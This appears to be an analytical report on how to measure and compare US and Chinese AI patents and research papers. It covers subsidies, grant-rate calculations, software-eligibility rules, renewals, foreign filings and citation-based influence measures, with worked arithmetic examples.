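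The result also depends on the measure. In an earlier version of the study, Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2024) compared each patent with those from the three years before and the three years after. A patent scored highly if it resembled later patents more than earlier ones. Average importance on this measure fell from 2000 to 2010 but then rose. Both versions cover patents only up to 2019, just before China overtook the United States in annual AI patents according to Fang and colleagues' data, so they can't show whether the recent surge in AI patents has lowered or raised average quality.

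### The withdrawal of subsidies

In January 2021, CNIPA ordered local governments to stop subsidising patent applications by the end of June. They could still subsidise granted invention patents, but could cover only up to half of the official fees and no renewal or attorney fees, according to a translation by China IPR (2021). This support also had to end by 2025. A follow-up notice required local governments to cut it by at least 25 percentage points a year, according to Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022).

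The new cap sharply reduced the subsidy for the applicant in the earlier example. The applicant could receive only half of the official fees, about 1,850 yuan, and only if the patent was granted. To break even, the patent would have to be worth at least 12,500 yuan, close to the threshold of 14,355 yuan without any support, and a worthless patent would lose money.

CNIPA also began a campaign against what it calls abnormal applications, including those that involve trading patents for reasons other than using the technology or naming false inventors, according to Mondaq's *What Are Abnormal/Junk Patent Applications?*. By December 2021, CNIPA had identified 815,000 such applications that year, and applicants had withdrawn 93.1% of those in the first three batches. The National Law Review (2021) estimated that roughly 15% of all Chinese applications were abnormal, based on about 5.2 million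 filings in 2020. That total appears to include utility models and designs, so the share among invention patents could differ considerably. Applicants were also under pressure from the regulator, so some of the withdrawn applications may have had value.

Local governments found other ways to spend money on patents. The National Law Review describes one set of local rules, issued after CNIPA's 2021 notice, that offered grants for turning patented technology into standards and for running agencies that obtain more than 200 patents a year. The rules seem to comply with the notice, but the agency grant still rewards volume. The tax break for high-technology companies and the national target also remain.

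Applications do not appear to have collapsed after filing subsidies ended. China's patent office, CNIPA, handled nearly 1.59 million in 2021, according to *Are Patents Indicative of Chinese Innovation?*, from the ChinaPower project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank. For 2023, China IPR reports that Chinese applicants filed 49,740 invention applications in the United States, about 3% of the number they filed at home. That implies roughly 1.7 million domestic applications, though the rounded percentage makes this imprecise. CNIPA's headline figures are now usually for grants rather than applications, a change that Mondaq's *Early warning cancellation of government subsidies may lead to drop of patent* reported in January 2021, just before the subsidy notice.

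China granted 7% fewer invention patents in 2025 than in 2024. The Hong Kong China News Agency (2026) reports 1.045 million grants for 2024, and CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports 972,000 for 2025. China Daily reports 453,000 for the first half of 2026, a pace about 7% below that of 2025. Because a grant usually takes two to four years, many of these patents come from applications filed after the filing subsidies ended. The timing is consistent with the end of subsidies having reduced grants, but stricter examination could produce the same decline. The totals cover all fields, so AI grants could still be rising.

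### Evidence that Chinese AI patents have value

Fang and colleagues argue against the view that subsidies explain Chinese AI patenting. They estimated what patents are worth to investors, using a method that Kogan and colleagues published in 2017. If a company's share price rises more than expected when it receives a patent, the method attributes part of the rise to the patent. In simplified form:

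value per patent = (r × M) ÷ (N × (1 − q))

Here r is the part of the share-price return attributed to new patents, M is the company's market value, N is the number of patents it received that day, and q is the probability that investors had already assigned to a grant. Suppose a company worth 100 billion yuan receives two patents, and the method attributes a return of 0.01%, or 10 million yuan, to them. If investors had put the probability of a grant at 50%, the share price already included half of the patents' value, so the two are worth 20 million yuan together, or 10 million each.

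By this measure, AI patents are worth more on average than other patents in both countries and in all seven AI subfields. In China, the gaps are largest in language processing, knowledge processing and vision. Fang and colleagues conclude that these results are hard to reconcile with a purely subsidy-driven explanation, at least for listed companies.

Estimates of patent value based on share prices are a fair reply to the claim that Chinese AI patents are worthless, but they don't show much more than that. The method assumes that no patent has a negative value, so every estimate is positive and only the differences between groups are informative. It also multiplies by the company's market value, so some of the AI premium could arise because large companies own more of the AI patents. A patent that helped a company keep its tax break would also be worth something to investors. Universities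 have no share price, so the estimates leave out the owners with the strongest non-commercial reasons to file.

The premium also can't show that Chinese and US AI patents are equally valuable, because it compares each country's AI patents with its own other patents. Suppose US AI patents were worth 12 units on average and other US patents 10, and the Chinese figures were 3 and 2. China would have the larger premium, 50% against 20%, but its AI patents would be worth only a quarter as much. Fang and colleagues find a lower average value in China, which they attribute to differences in market size and company valuations.

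For universities and state-owned companies, Fang and colleagues looked instead at whether private companies cite their patents. They divided each group's share of those citations by its share of patents, then scaled the results to add up to 1. For citations from Chinese private companies' AI patents, the values were 0.467 for private companies, 0.321 for state-owned companies and 0.212 for universities and research institutes. Because the last two values add up to 0.533, they conclude that private companies are more likely to build on state-sector inventions than on those of other private companies.

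The conclusion doesn't follow, because it compares two groups with one. If private companies had no preference, each of the three groups would score 0.333, so the two state-sector groups together would score 0.667, which is higher than the actual 0.533. Per patent, private companies cite state-owned companies about 69% as often as private ones, and universities about 45% as often. Some of that gap may come from companies citing their own earlier patents, if the data include such citations.

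Both rates are still higher than those for non-AI patents, which are about 57% and 41%. Boeing and colleagues also found that, across all fields, state-owned companies' patents were more important than private companies' in almost every year. Private companies evidently use some of the AI research that China's state sector patents, even though they cite a university patent less than half as often as a private company's.

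## Grant rates and the rules behind them

A patent office's grant rate is the share of applications that end in a patent. Offices calculate it in different ways, and a common shortcut can give less than half the true figure. Rules on software patents can also change the rate even if the technology stays the same. The rate may therefore not reflect how strict an office's examiners are or how good its applicants' inventions are, though commentators often treat it as a sign of one or the other.

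### Following one year's applications

The most reliable grant rate comes from following all the applications filed in one period until each succeeds or fails:

grant rate = 100 × applications granted ÷ (applications granted + applications refused or abandoned)

Crouch (2026) calculated grant rates by filing month for published US utility patent applications. About 71% of those filed in 2001 became patents. The rate fell to 59% for applications filed in May 2006, then rose to 82% for those filed in early 2020. The calculation leaves out pending applications, which make up less than 10% of the total for filing months before late 2021. Rates for later months are provisional, and Crouch expects them to fall as the remaining applications reach an outcome.

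The grant rate also depends on what counts as a success. In the United States, an applicant can file a continuation, a follow-up application based on an earlier one. In *What is the Probability of Receiving a U.S. Patent?*, Carley and Hegde followed 2.15 million applications and found that only 55.8% became patents without continuation procedures. The applications dated from 1996 to 2005, and the researchers tracked them until June 2013, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds That Getting a Patent is Becoming More Difficult*. The 55.8% excludes inventors who abandoned the original application but won a patent through a continuation.

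### The error in the shortcut

Many comparisons divide this year's grants by this year's applications. Suppose applicants file 1,000 applications this year, 60% of them succeed after exactly three years, and filings grow by 30% a year. Three years from now, the office will grant 600 patents and receive 2,197 new applications. Dividing the grants by the applications gives about 27%, although the true rate is 60%.

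If g is the yearly growth in filings and n is the number of years from filing to grant, then:

shortcut rate = true rate ÷ (1 + g)^n

If filings grew by 10% a year, the shortcut would give 45%. If they shrank by 5% a year, it would give 70%. The shortcut therefore makes a fast-growing patent system look stricter than it is and a shrinking one look more lenient. Growth of 30% a year is realistic for AI, since Stanford HAI's worldwide count of AI patents rose by an average of about 29% a year from 2010 to 2024.

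The shortcut can also get the direction of change wrong. The table applies it to totals for all technologies from the IP5 Offices' *IP5 Statistics Report 2024 Edition* (2025), published jointly by the world's five largest patent offices.

| Office | Shortcut, 2023 | Shortcut, 2024 | Official grant rate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 54.9% | 57.2% | Rose |
| United States | 52.7% | 53.0% | Fell |
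| European Patent Office | 52.4% | 55.0% | Fell |
| Japan | 69.8% | 65.3% | Rose |
| South Korea | 55.4% | 51.9% | Rose |

Only for China did the shortcut move in the same direction as the official rate.

Japan's figures for 2025 are an extreme case. Mondaq reports that applications rose 17% because of an unusual surge of more than 82,000 applications in December, while grants fell. Using the preliminary total of 358,317 applications in the IP5 Offices' *Key IP5 Statistical Indicators 2025* (2026), the shortcut of dividing the year's grants by its applications would give at most 56%, down from 65% the year before. Japan's official registration rate barely changed, at 61.7%.

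The US result has a further problem because the application totals include requests for continued examination, according to the previous year's five-office report (in a Chinese translation from the trade promotion body CCPIT). With such a request, an applicant pays for another round of examination of the same application. Applicants made 134,241 of these requests in 2023. Without them, the shortcut would give 68% for that year instead of 53%.

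### Current rates at the three offices

Following applications to their outcome takes years, so offices usually publish a disposal rate instead. It covers the applications that reached an outcome in a given period, whenever the applicants filed them:

disposal rate = 100 × grants in the period ÷ (grants + refusals + abandonments in the period)

Growth in filings distorts this rate much less, because the failures also come from earlier years. In the example above, if unsuccessful applications took four years instead of three, the disposal rate would be 66%, fairly close to the true 60%.

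*The Real-Time View* (Crouch, 2026) puts the US disposal rate at about 75%. The USPTO has two official versions of the rate. The one it supplies for the five-office report does not count requests for continued examination as disposals, but its usual "allowance rate" does. If 75 applications succeed, 25 fail and applicants make 30 such requests, the first version gives 75% and the second gives 58%.

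AI applications do not seem to have been allowed less often than others in the United States. An older analysis on Mondaq put their average allowance rate since 2001 at about 80%, based on the seven examining groups that handled the most AI filings. It used commercial data and may have calculated the rate differently from Crouch, so the small gap between 80% and the general rate means little.

The European Patent Office (EPO) also divides grants by disposals. *Trends and Statistics from the European Patent Office* (2026), by the patent attorney firm Reddie & Grose, puts the grant rate for all fields above 50% but does not give a formula. Comparing disposal rates between offices requires care because Japan and South Korea leave out applications withdrawn before the examiner's first response, which raises their rates. The EPO's definition has no such exception.

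The five-office report says that China's grant rate rose in 2024 but does not give a formula for it. Dividing grants by the filings of two or three years earlier gives a rough estimate of about 65% for 2024 and 58–60% for 2025, again for all fields. Chinese examiners therefore probably accept a smaller share of applications than US examiners do, but the difference for AI alone could be larger or smaller.

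### How US software rules change the numbers

US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, which include mathematical methods. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court applied its two-step test from 2012. An examiner first asks whether a patent claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the examiner asks whether the claim adds enough to make it a patentable invention. Running the idea on an ordinary computer is not enough.

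Frumkin, Pairolero and colleagues (2024) found in *Patent eligibility after Alice* that the Alice ruling reduced favourable eligibility decisions by 31% across a broad set of technologies and raised legal uncertainty in examination by 26%. The effect was greatest for business methods. Crouch (2026) searched the text of several million rejections for eligibility grounds in *Sixteen Years of §101*. In the groups that examine e-commerce and finance, the share of rejections with such grounds rose from roughly 30–40% to about 90%.

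*Alice* may have had little effect on AI patent applications. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend found that examination statistics for other software-related groups, including those handling AI, were nearly the same before and after the decision. An AI system for approving loans could still have been harder to patent if the USPTO assigned the application to a finance group.

In January 2019, the USPTO told examiners to accept claims that put an abstract idea to practical use. A year later, applications in the technologies affected by *Alice* were 25% less likely to receive an eligibility rejection in the examiner's first response, according to the USPTO. Its economists measured uncertainty by how much rejection rates varied, and found that it fell by 44%. The USPTO's *Adjusting to Alice* (2020) concludes that guidance to examiners had largely reversed the effects of the *Alice* decision. The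 office was assessing its own policy, but Crouch's data also show a very sharp drop in eligibility rejections, even though the courts had not changed the law.

The guidance explains at most part of the recovery. The law firm Fenwick found that the ratio of allowed to abandoned applications in business-method groups had already risen 62% in 2017. Eligibility rejections began rising slowly again in 2021, although the guidance had not formally changed. Crouch found that a shift towards riskier technologies did not explain this increase, which he attributes mainly to the change of leadership at the USPTO.

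Patents granted under more lenient guidance may not survive a lawsuit. The appeals court for patent cases does not defer to the USPTO's guidance, so judges can invalidate a software patent even if the examiner followed that guidance correctly.

### The Desjardins decision

In *Ex parte Desjardins* (September 2025), the applicant claimed a way to train a machine learning model on a series of tasks without "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning a new task destroys what the model learned from earlier ones. The USPTO's appeal board had rejected the claims as an abstract idea. A review panel agreed that they involved mathematics but overturned the rejection because the method improved how the model itself worked.

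The USPTO made the decision binding in November 2025 and added it to the examiners' manual in December. Kim (2025) told examiners in a memo, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, that the update was not meant to introduce any new practice. Even so, the share of eligibility rejections that the board upheld on appeal fell from 88.3% in the first three quarters of 2025 to 75.4% in the fourth (Borella and DeGroft, 2026).

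Examiners responded much less, except in AI. Crouch found only a small drop in eligibility rejections across all technologies. But in the group that covers AI and machine learning, the rejection rate fell from 68–74% in the first seven months of 2025 to about 60–63% from December, according to Juristat's *How Patent Prosecution Strategies and Behaviors Are Evolving Amidst a Changing USPTO*. These findings are compatible because AI is a small part of all examination. *Desjardins* may not explain the whole drop in AI, since examiners had already been told in an August 2025 memo to settle close calls in the applicant's favour.

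The effect on AI grants will probably be smaller than the fall in rejections, because applicants can answer a rejection by narrowing their claims, and many rejected applications eventually succeed. If the rules raise the number of US AI patents, someone looking only at the totals could mistake the increase for a surge in invention.

### Technical tests in Europe and China

European law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patenting. The EPO accepts a claim that involves a computer as an invention, but when it decides whether the invention is obvious, it counts only the features that help solve a technical problem. Detecting irregular heartbeats with a neural network in a heart monitor is a technical purpose, but sorting documents purely by what their text says is not, however clever the algorithm is. A company could therefore make real progress in language processing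 and still have less to patent in Europe than a maker of medical devices.

China also requires a technical solution to a technical problem. In 2024, CNIPA issued guidelines for AI patent applications, and its revised examination guidelines took effect, according to the National Law Review's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The 13.5% rise in China's patent grants in all fields that year is poor evidence that the new rules had an effect. CNIPA also cut its average examination time from 16.0 to 15.5 months, and clearing an extra half-month of work could by itself add about 4% to a year's grants. Measuring the rules' effect would require comparing similar AI applications examined before and after the change.

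### Renewal as a test of value

Analysts who distrust raw totals often count only patents that pass a stricter test, such as whether the owner keeps paying renewal fees, since few companies will pay for years to protect something worthless. According to the IP5 Offices, owners keep 44% of US patents in force for the full 20 years from filing, compared with 26% of Chinese patents and 15% of those granted by the EPO.

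Differences in fee schedules account for part of this gap. US owners pay only three times, at 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years after grant, and the last payment covers the rest of the patent's life. Chinese owners pay every year. More than half of US patents last at least 16 years from filing, and more than half of Chinese patents last at least 14, a much smaller difference than the 20-year figures suggest. European owners have to renew separately in each country, which helps explain the EPO's low figure.

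Renewal also depends on price. Patently-O (2026) found that the share of US patent owners who paid all three renewal fees rose from about 41% in 2002 to 52% around 2012–13 and has since fallen to about 40%. The final fee for large companies rose from $3,100 in 2001 to $8,280 in 2025, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that patents have become less useful.

The main weakness of renewal data for AI is that they come too late. Patents that had reached 20 years by 2024 date from 2004 or earlier, long before the boom in AI patenting. The first renewal fee for a US patent granted in 2024 is not due until 2027 or 2028.

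### Filing abroad and in several offices

Filing abroad gives an earlier signal. The applicant must pay for lawyers and often translation, and a second office examines the invention independently. According to China IPR, Chinese applicants filed 49,740 applications in the US in 2023, equal to about 3% of their filings at home. That figure compares two totals from the same year, but tracking individual inventions gives a similar result. According to the IP5 Offices, 2.7% of inventions first filed in China in 2020 led to a US application, while 27.4% of those first filed in the United States led to a Chinese one.

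A stricter measure counts only inventions filed in several major offices. ChinaPower gives 2020 totals for "triadic" patents, which require filings in the United States, Europe and Japan. The five-office report also counts patent families with filings in all five regions. The table compares these measures, none of which is limited to AI.

| Measure | China | United States | China ÷ United States |
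|---|---|---|---|
| Patents granted by the country's own office, 2024 | 1,044,777 | 319,815 | 3.3 |
| Invention applications filed in the other country, 2023 | 49,740 | 40,380 | 1.2 |
| Triadic patents, 2020 | 5,897 | 13,040 | 0.45 |
| Families in all five regions, first filed in 2020 | about 3,800 | about 10,100 | 0.38 |

China's lead shrinks as the counting criteria get stricter, and the United States is well ahead of China in the multi-office counts. But Japan had 17,469 triadic patents in 2020, more than either country. Japanese and US applicants have an advantage in the triadic count because one of the three offices is their own, while Chinese applicants must file at three foreign offices. The five-region count removes that advantage, since applicants from each region need four foreign filings, but the United States still leads.

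Counting patents at a single foreign office has an even stronger home effect. In 2023, US residents received 148,071 US patents and Chinese applicants 24,044, a ratio of 6.2 to 1. Stanford HAI's figures for AI patents in 2024 happen to show the same ratio in China's favour. Both ratios depend heavily on where companies choose to file.

That choice depends partly on exports. A US patent is worth little to a company with no plans to enter the US market. The electricity company State Grid could develop an excellent system for predicting power failures and have no reason to patent it abroad, while a phone maker might patent a minor improvement in every country where it sells phones. ChinaPower notes that a few large exporters in computing, communications and consumer electronics hold the relatively small number of Chinese patents filed with the USPTO. A low rate of foreign filing can therefore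 reflect weak inventions, a large home market or both.

The distortions seen at home also affect foreign filings. The National Law Review suggests that South Africa became a leading destination for Chinese applications because filing there was cheap and China paid high subsidies for foreign patents until 2025. China IPR reports that by 2025 the USPTO had identified more than 3,900 applications affected by falsified signatures and related irregularities, and had terminated proceedings on more than 3,400. These cases span several years and make up a small fraction of Chinese filings in the United States.

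## Patent citations as a measure of influence

Renewals and foreign filings mostly show what a patent's owner thinks it is worth, whereas citations come from later patents. The United States leads China by a wide margin in citations to AI patents. US disclosure rules and a mismatch of dates exaggerate this lead, but some of it remains after researchers correct for them.

### Who adds a citation, and why

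Applicants for a US patent must tell the USPTO about any earlier work they know of that could affect whether the invention deserves a patent, but they don't have to search for it. Deliberately withholding a relevant document can make the whole patent unenforceable, while listing an irrelevant one has almost no downside, so patent lawyers tend to list everything they have. The examiner then adds documents from the official search. In Europe and China, examiners supply most of the citations.

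Science-Metrix's *Technical Documentation Translation Report SEI2026* (2026), which explains how the research firm prepares patent data for a US government report, lists 267 million citations for the USPTO and 14 million for the EPO, where examiners cite only the most relevant earlier work. Part of that gap reflects the larger number of US patents.

Long reference lists favour some countries because applicants and examiners tend to cite patents from their own office. Suppose two inventions are equally useful, one patented only in the United States and the other only in China, and each is relevant to 100 later patents at the office where it was patented. If US applicants list a relevant patent 60% of the time and Chinese examiners do so 10% of the time, the US invention receives 60 citations and the Chinese one 10. The same effect helps Japan, South Korea and any other country whose companies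 patent heavily in the United States.

The meaning of a citation also depends on who added it. A lawyer or examiner may have found the cited patent after the invention was finished, and the inventor may never have seen it. A citation is therefore better evidence that two inventions are related than that one led to the other.

### Fifteen years of citations, one year of grants

Stanford HAI reports two citation measures for AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024. It counts the citations by patent family.

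| Origin of the AI patents | Share of all forward citations | Estimated share still uncited after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51.9% | 19% |
| China | 29.8% | 44% |
| Japan | 6.9% | 32% |
| South Korea | 4.8% | 42% |
| Europe | 4.2% | 35% |
| Rest of the world | 2.5% | 44% |

Stanford HAI contrasts the US share of AI patent citations (51.9%) with the US share of AI patents (12.1%) and takes the gap as a sign of influence. China has 29.8% of the citations and 74.2% of the patents. From these figures, the average US AI patent would appear to receive about 11 times as many citations as the average Chinese one.

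The comparison doesn't work because the citation shares cover fifteen years of patents, while the patent shares cover only 2024. The US share of AI grants was much higher earlier in the period, peaking at 42.8% in 2015, and many of the patents behind the country's 51.9% citation share date from those years.

Santarlasci and colleagues' December 2025 study of Europe's position in AI covers patents and citations for the same years, 2010 to 2023. US applicants held about 19% of the AI patents whose owners' countries were known, and those patents received 47% of the citations. US patents averaged about 14.3 citations each and Chinese patents about 3.0, a ratio of 4.8 to 1 instead of 11 to 1. The dates probably account for most of the difference between the two ratios, but may not account for all of it, because the two sources credit patents to countries differently.

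Even the 4.8 to 1 ratio overstates the United States' lead, because its patents are older on average and have had longer to collect citations. For example, two countries might each have 200 equally good patents, with each patent receiving one citation a year. If country A's patents were split evenly between 2015 and 2023, while country B had 20 from 2015 and 180 from 2023, A's patents would have 1,000 citations by the end of 2024 and B's would have 360. Country A would appear almost three times as influential only because more of its patents were granted earlier.

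Citations are also spread unevenly, which averages don't show. In the data of Santarlasci and colleagues, the median AI patent family has two citations, the mean is seven, and the most-cited family has 2,098. A fairly small number of patents can therefore determine a country's total.

The uncited shares deal better with age. They come from a survival curve, a method that medical researchers use when some patients have been in a study for only a short time. At each age, the calculation uses only the patents old enough to observe:

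share still uncited = (1 − share first cited in year 1) × (1 − share first cited in year 2) × …

Each year's share is a percentage of the patents that were still uncited when that year began. If 20% get their first citation in year 1, and 25% of the remaining patents get one in year 2, the estimated share still uncited after two years is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%. A patent published last year counts towards the year 1 share and then drops out of the calculation, so China's many recent patents aren't automatically treated as patents that will never be cited.

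Santarlasci and colleagues used this method on patents granted up to 2023 and found similar gaps, with about 15% of US, 37% of Chinese and 40% of South Korean patents remaining uncited. Chinese patents gained first citations at roughly the same pace as Japanese and European patents for about two years after publication, then fell behind. The method assumes that recent patents will follow the same path as older ones, which is uncertain for a country whose output has grown so fast. It also can't correct for US disclosure rules, since a single mention in a very long list is enough for a patent to count as cited.

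### Inflation and the usual corrections

Citation inflation in patents follows from simple arithmetic:

citations made in a year = new patents × average length of a reference list

If the number of new patents doubles and the average patent cites 15 references instead of 10, the total number of citations they make triples. A patent that receives 12 citations after the change may then be no more influential than one that received four before it.

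Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg describe two standard corrections in *The NBER Patent Citation Data File* (2001). The simpler one divides a patent's citations by the average for patents from the same year and field. A 2015 patent with 12 citations, where the average is eight, scores 1.5, and so does a 2021 patent with three citations where the average is two. The other correction scales up the counts for young patents, using an estimate of how citations normally build up over a patent's life. If patents in a field usually receive 30% of their citations in the first three years, a three-year-old patent with three citations should end up with about ten.

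Dividing by the average also removes any real difference in patent quality between years, because every year's average becomes 1. Dividing by a separate average for each country would remove the national differences that the comparison is meant to measure, so the average has to be worldwide.

Neither correction deals with very long reference lists. In *Patent Citations Reexamined* (2020), Kuhn, Younge and Marco showed that a small minority of US patent applications had come to generate a large majority of citations, and that citing and cited patents had become much less similar technologically. A study that weights every citation equally therefore mostly measures the citing habits of a few applicants.

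Citation rankings can look absurd even after correcting for year and field. The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026), a US government report, ranks owners of US patents by the share of their 2021 patents that are among the 1% most cited. An average owner would score 1%. Narrative Science, a company that made software for turning data into written reports, scores 100% on 15 patents, and True Velocity, an ammunition company, scores 100% on 37. These scores probably reflect owners repeatedly citing their own earlier, closely related patents rather than every patent being exceptional, although the ranking doesn't identify who made the citations.

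For international comparisons, Science-Metrix weights each citation by the length of the list it appears in:

weighted citations = sum of (1 ÷ number of patent families on each citing family's list)

Each citing patent family has a total weight of one, split equally among the documents it cites, so a lawyer who lists everything has no more influence on the count than an examiner who picks out five documents. If one later family cites an invention in a list of three and another cites it in a list of six, the invention gets 1/3 + 1/6, or 0.5, instead of 2. An entry in a list of 500 would add only 0.002.

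This weighting removes most of the advantage of long US citation lists, but it doesn't remove home bias. If each new patent family has the same total weight, the country with the most new patents has the most effect on the result, and its inventors and examiners will give many of their citations to domestic work. The weighting could therefore tilt the result towards China.

Citation counts are also limited in what they can measure. Higham, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2021) compared common indicators of patent quality, including forward citations, renewals and share-price reactions, and, according to Santarlasci and colleagues, found that they generally gave conflicting results about which patents were good. Some conflict is to be expected, because a patent can be valuable to its owner without being useful to other inventors, but it means that one indicator can't be used to confirm another.

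### A fairer comparison

A fair comparison of US and Chinese AI patents would use patents from the same year and field, count citations over equal periods, and adjust for the length of reference lists. It would credit each patent to the country where its inventors live rather than the country where it was filed, and separate domestic citations from foreign ones.

The National Science Board has published an index that does all of this except separate out domestic citations. It gives the percentage of a country's AI patent families that are among the world's 1% most cited for their year, after the weighting by list length. A country whose patents were exactly average would score 1. The board waits at least three years before scoring a patent, so the latest year available is 2021.

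US inventors had a citation score of 2.74 for AI patents granted in 2010 and 1.73 for those granted in 2021. Japan's and the European Union's scores rose over that period, while China's changed little. China's score for 2021 was almost certainly lower than that of the US. Countries' scores must average about 1 when weighted by their number of patents, and inventors in China had more than half of the world's new AI patent families by 2022. A country with about half the patents can't score 1.73 unless almost every other country scores close to zero.

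US AI patents are therefore still more likely than average to be among the most cited, but their advantage is much smaller than it appears from the headline shares. It is also smaller than the US advantage in biotechnology, where US patents from 2021 score 3.07.

The fall from 2.74 to 1.73 doesn't necessarily mean that US inventions became less useful. Chinese patents make up a larger share of the patents that could cite the 2021 group, and they mostly cite Chinese work. The 2010 patents also had much longer to collect citations, since the index counts citations to them through 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Highly cited patents granted in artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy* (2026). Comparing patents within each year keeps the comparison between countries fair, but inventions that catch on slowly have had little chance to affect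 the 2021 score.

### Who cites whom across the Pacific

Two of the main sources appear to contradict each other about citations between the United States and China. Stanford HAI states that US filings often cite Chinese patents and that Chinese filings cite US patents far less. Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI inventors rely more on US work than US inventors do on Chinese work.

The citation counts in Santarlasci and colleagues support Fang's team. Chinese patents cited US AI patents 137,950 times between 2010 and 2023, while US patents cited Chinese AI patents 26,331 times. This is a gap of more than five to one in the opposite direction from Stanford HAI's statement, even though Santarlasci's team used the AI Index's own patent data. Stanford HAI's newer figures add one year and credit patents differently, but neither change seems likely to reverse a gap that large. The sentence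 in the AI Index most probably has the two countries the wrong way round.

The table uses the same counts to show where each country's citations go. The percentages cover only citations to AI patents from these five places.

| Citing patents from | To US patents | To Chinese patents | To domestic patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 3% | 80% |
| China | 17% | 73% | 73% |
| Japan | 34% | 4% | 51% |
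| South Korea | 34% | 5% | 44% |
| European Union | 59% | 5% | 21% |

AI patents from the United States and China are 78% similar, measured by overlap in technical classes, so differences in subject don't explain why the two countries cite each other so little.

Patents from Japan, South Korea and the European Union offer a useful check, because home bias doesn't tilt their citations towards either the United States or China. Together they cited US AI patents 8.4 times as often as Chinese ones, although China had 2.7 times as many to cite. Some of this gap comes from the age of US patents and from the many US filings by Japanese and South Korean companies, which are subject to US disclosure rules.

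Fang and colleagues counted in the other direction. Santarlasci's team started with AI patents and looked for later patents on any subject that cited them. Fang's team started with the AI patents granted by the USPTO and CNIPA and looked at what those patents cited, whether or not the cited patents were about AI. They took the citations from Google Patents and adjusted for the number of patents available to cite:

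relative citation propensity = (citations to foreign patents ÷ foreign patents available) ÷ (citations to domestic patents ÷ domestic patents available)

Fang and colleagues calculated how likely a foreign patent was to be cited relative to a domestic one, with a value of 1 meaning equally likely. They did this for each year, counting only patents granted before that year as available to cite. By this measure, Chinese AI patents cited US work more than other Chinese patents did, while US AI patents cited Chinese work less than other US patents did. The imbalance was greatest in fields based on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware.

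The same formula gives a rough result for the totals in Santarlasci and colleagues. Patents from China were about 64% as likely to cite a US AI patent as a Chinese one. Patents from the United States were only about 1% as likely to cite a Chinese AI patent as a US one. The direction is the same in both datasets, despite their different definitions of AI and opposite starting points.

Fang's team also found that cross-border citation had risen fairly steadily since 2005, in AI and in other fields. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, in which Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI) summarises the study, describes this as a deepening dependence on the US frontier. An earlier study of many technologies by Han and colleagues found that links between the two countries strengthened in the early 2000s and later weakened.

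The adjustment for available patents may itself have produced some of the rise in China's figure. Suppose Chinese patents always make one citation to US work for every four to Chinese work. If both countries have the same number of patents available, the propensity is 0.25. If China's stock then doubles with patents that nobody cites, the propensity rises to 0.5, although citing behaviour hasn't changed. Fang and colleagues intended the adjustment to remove the effect of China's rapid growth, and it does so if new patents attract citations at the same rate as old ones. That is doubtful because such a large share of Chinese AI patents is uncited. The five-to-one gap in the raw counts doesn't depend on this adjustment.

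"Reliance" is also a strong word for what the citations show. Examiners supply most citations in China, so many references to US patents may come from an examiner's search rather than the inventor's reading. US applicants and examiners may overlook relevant patents written in Chinese. The imbalance is so large that it probably reflects some real difference in who learns from whom, but search habits affect its exact size as much as learning does.

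### Europe's position

European patents cite US AI patents nearly three times as often as they cite European ones. Santarlasci and colleagues see this as a sign that Europe adapts technology developed elsewhere. Europe's own AI patents still do fairly well. Patents from the five places in the table cited them about as many times as they cited South Korea's, although South Korea had more than twice as many patents. European patents also received their first citations faster than Japanese ones.

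The researchers take this as evidence of high quality, and it may be. But European companies that patent in the United States benefit from the longer reference lists there, and the study doesn't adjust for list length. Europe's result could therefore be partly due to where its companies file.

The team studied what drives citations between countries with a gravity model, which economists developed to predict trade from the size of two economies and the distance between them. After allowing for economic size and research spending, doubling the distance between two countries reduced the expected number of citations by about 40%. When the team added the countries' numbers of AI patents and the similarity of their technology, the reduction shrank to about 5%. Most of the apparent effect of distance had come from differences in how much AI each country patents. A common official language still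 raised expected citations by more than half, which may help explain why US patents cite so little Chinese work.

European Union membership had no statistically significant effect in this model. Santarlasci and colleagues conclude that integration has not yet created a single European system for AI invention. The estimates are imprecise, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible, but they provide no evidence that European inventors draw on one another's AI patents the way American or Chinese inventors do.

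## Shares of paper citations and how they are inflated

In papers, unlike patents, China leads the United States in both volume and citations. Stanford HAI credits China with 17.8% of AI papers in 2024 and 20.6% of citations, and the United States with 7.3% of papers and 12.6% of citations. Both paper shares are too low because many papers have no recorded country. China's citation share is too high because Chinese researchers cite one another heavily, and a rough correction removes most of China's citation lead over the United States.

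### Papers without a country

Stanford's data gives no country for 39.3% of the AI papers from 2024. The countries come from the OpenAlex database, which relies on the institutions that authors list. If a paper lists none, OpenAlex may infer one from the author's recent publications, but this fails for authors who have published little else.

Leaving out the unknown papers gives more realistic shares:

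share of papers with a known country = published share ÷ (1 − unknown share)

Dividing China's 17.8% by 0.607 gives a share of about 29%. The same calculation gives the US 12%, about the same as India, and Europe 18%. These figures assume that papers with no recorded country come from each country in the same proportions as the rest. Without that assumption, China's true share could be from 18%, if none of the unknown papers were Chinese, to 57%, if all of them were.

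Other counts suggest that 29% is about right. A white paper from three Chinese and international research organisations gives China 29% of AI papers in 2024, according to Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running*. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) puts the share at 33% for the same year. The white paper's count of 273,900 Chinese papers implies a world total of about 944,000, more than three times Stanford's 258,000, so the definition of an AI paper evidently changes the total far more than it changes China's share.

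Missing data distort comparisons between countries less than they distort trends. If affiliations go missing equally often in every country, China has 2.4 times as many papers as the United States with or without the papers whose country is unknown. But the share of papers with no known country jumped in 2024, which Stanford attributes to changes in the database's coverage, and the US share fell by 3 percentage points in the same year. If about 14% of papers had lacked a country in 2023, the jump would explain the whole fall.

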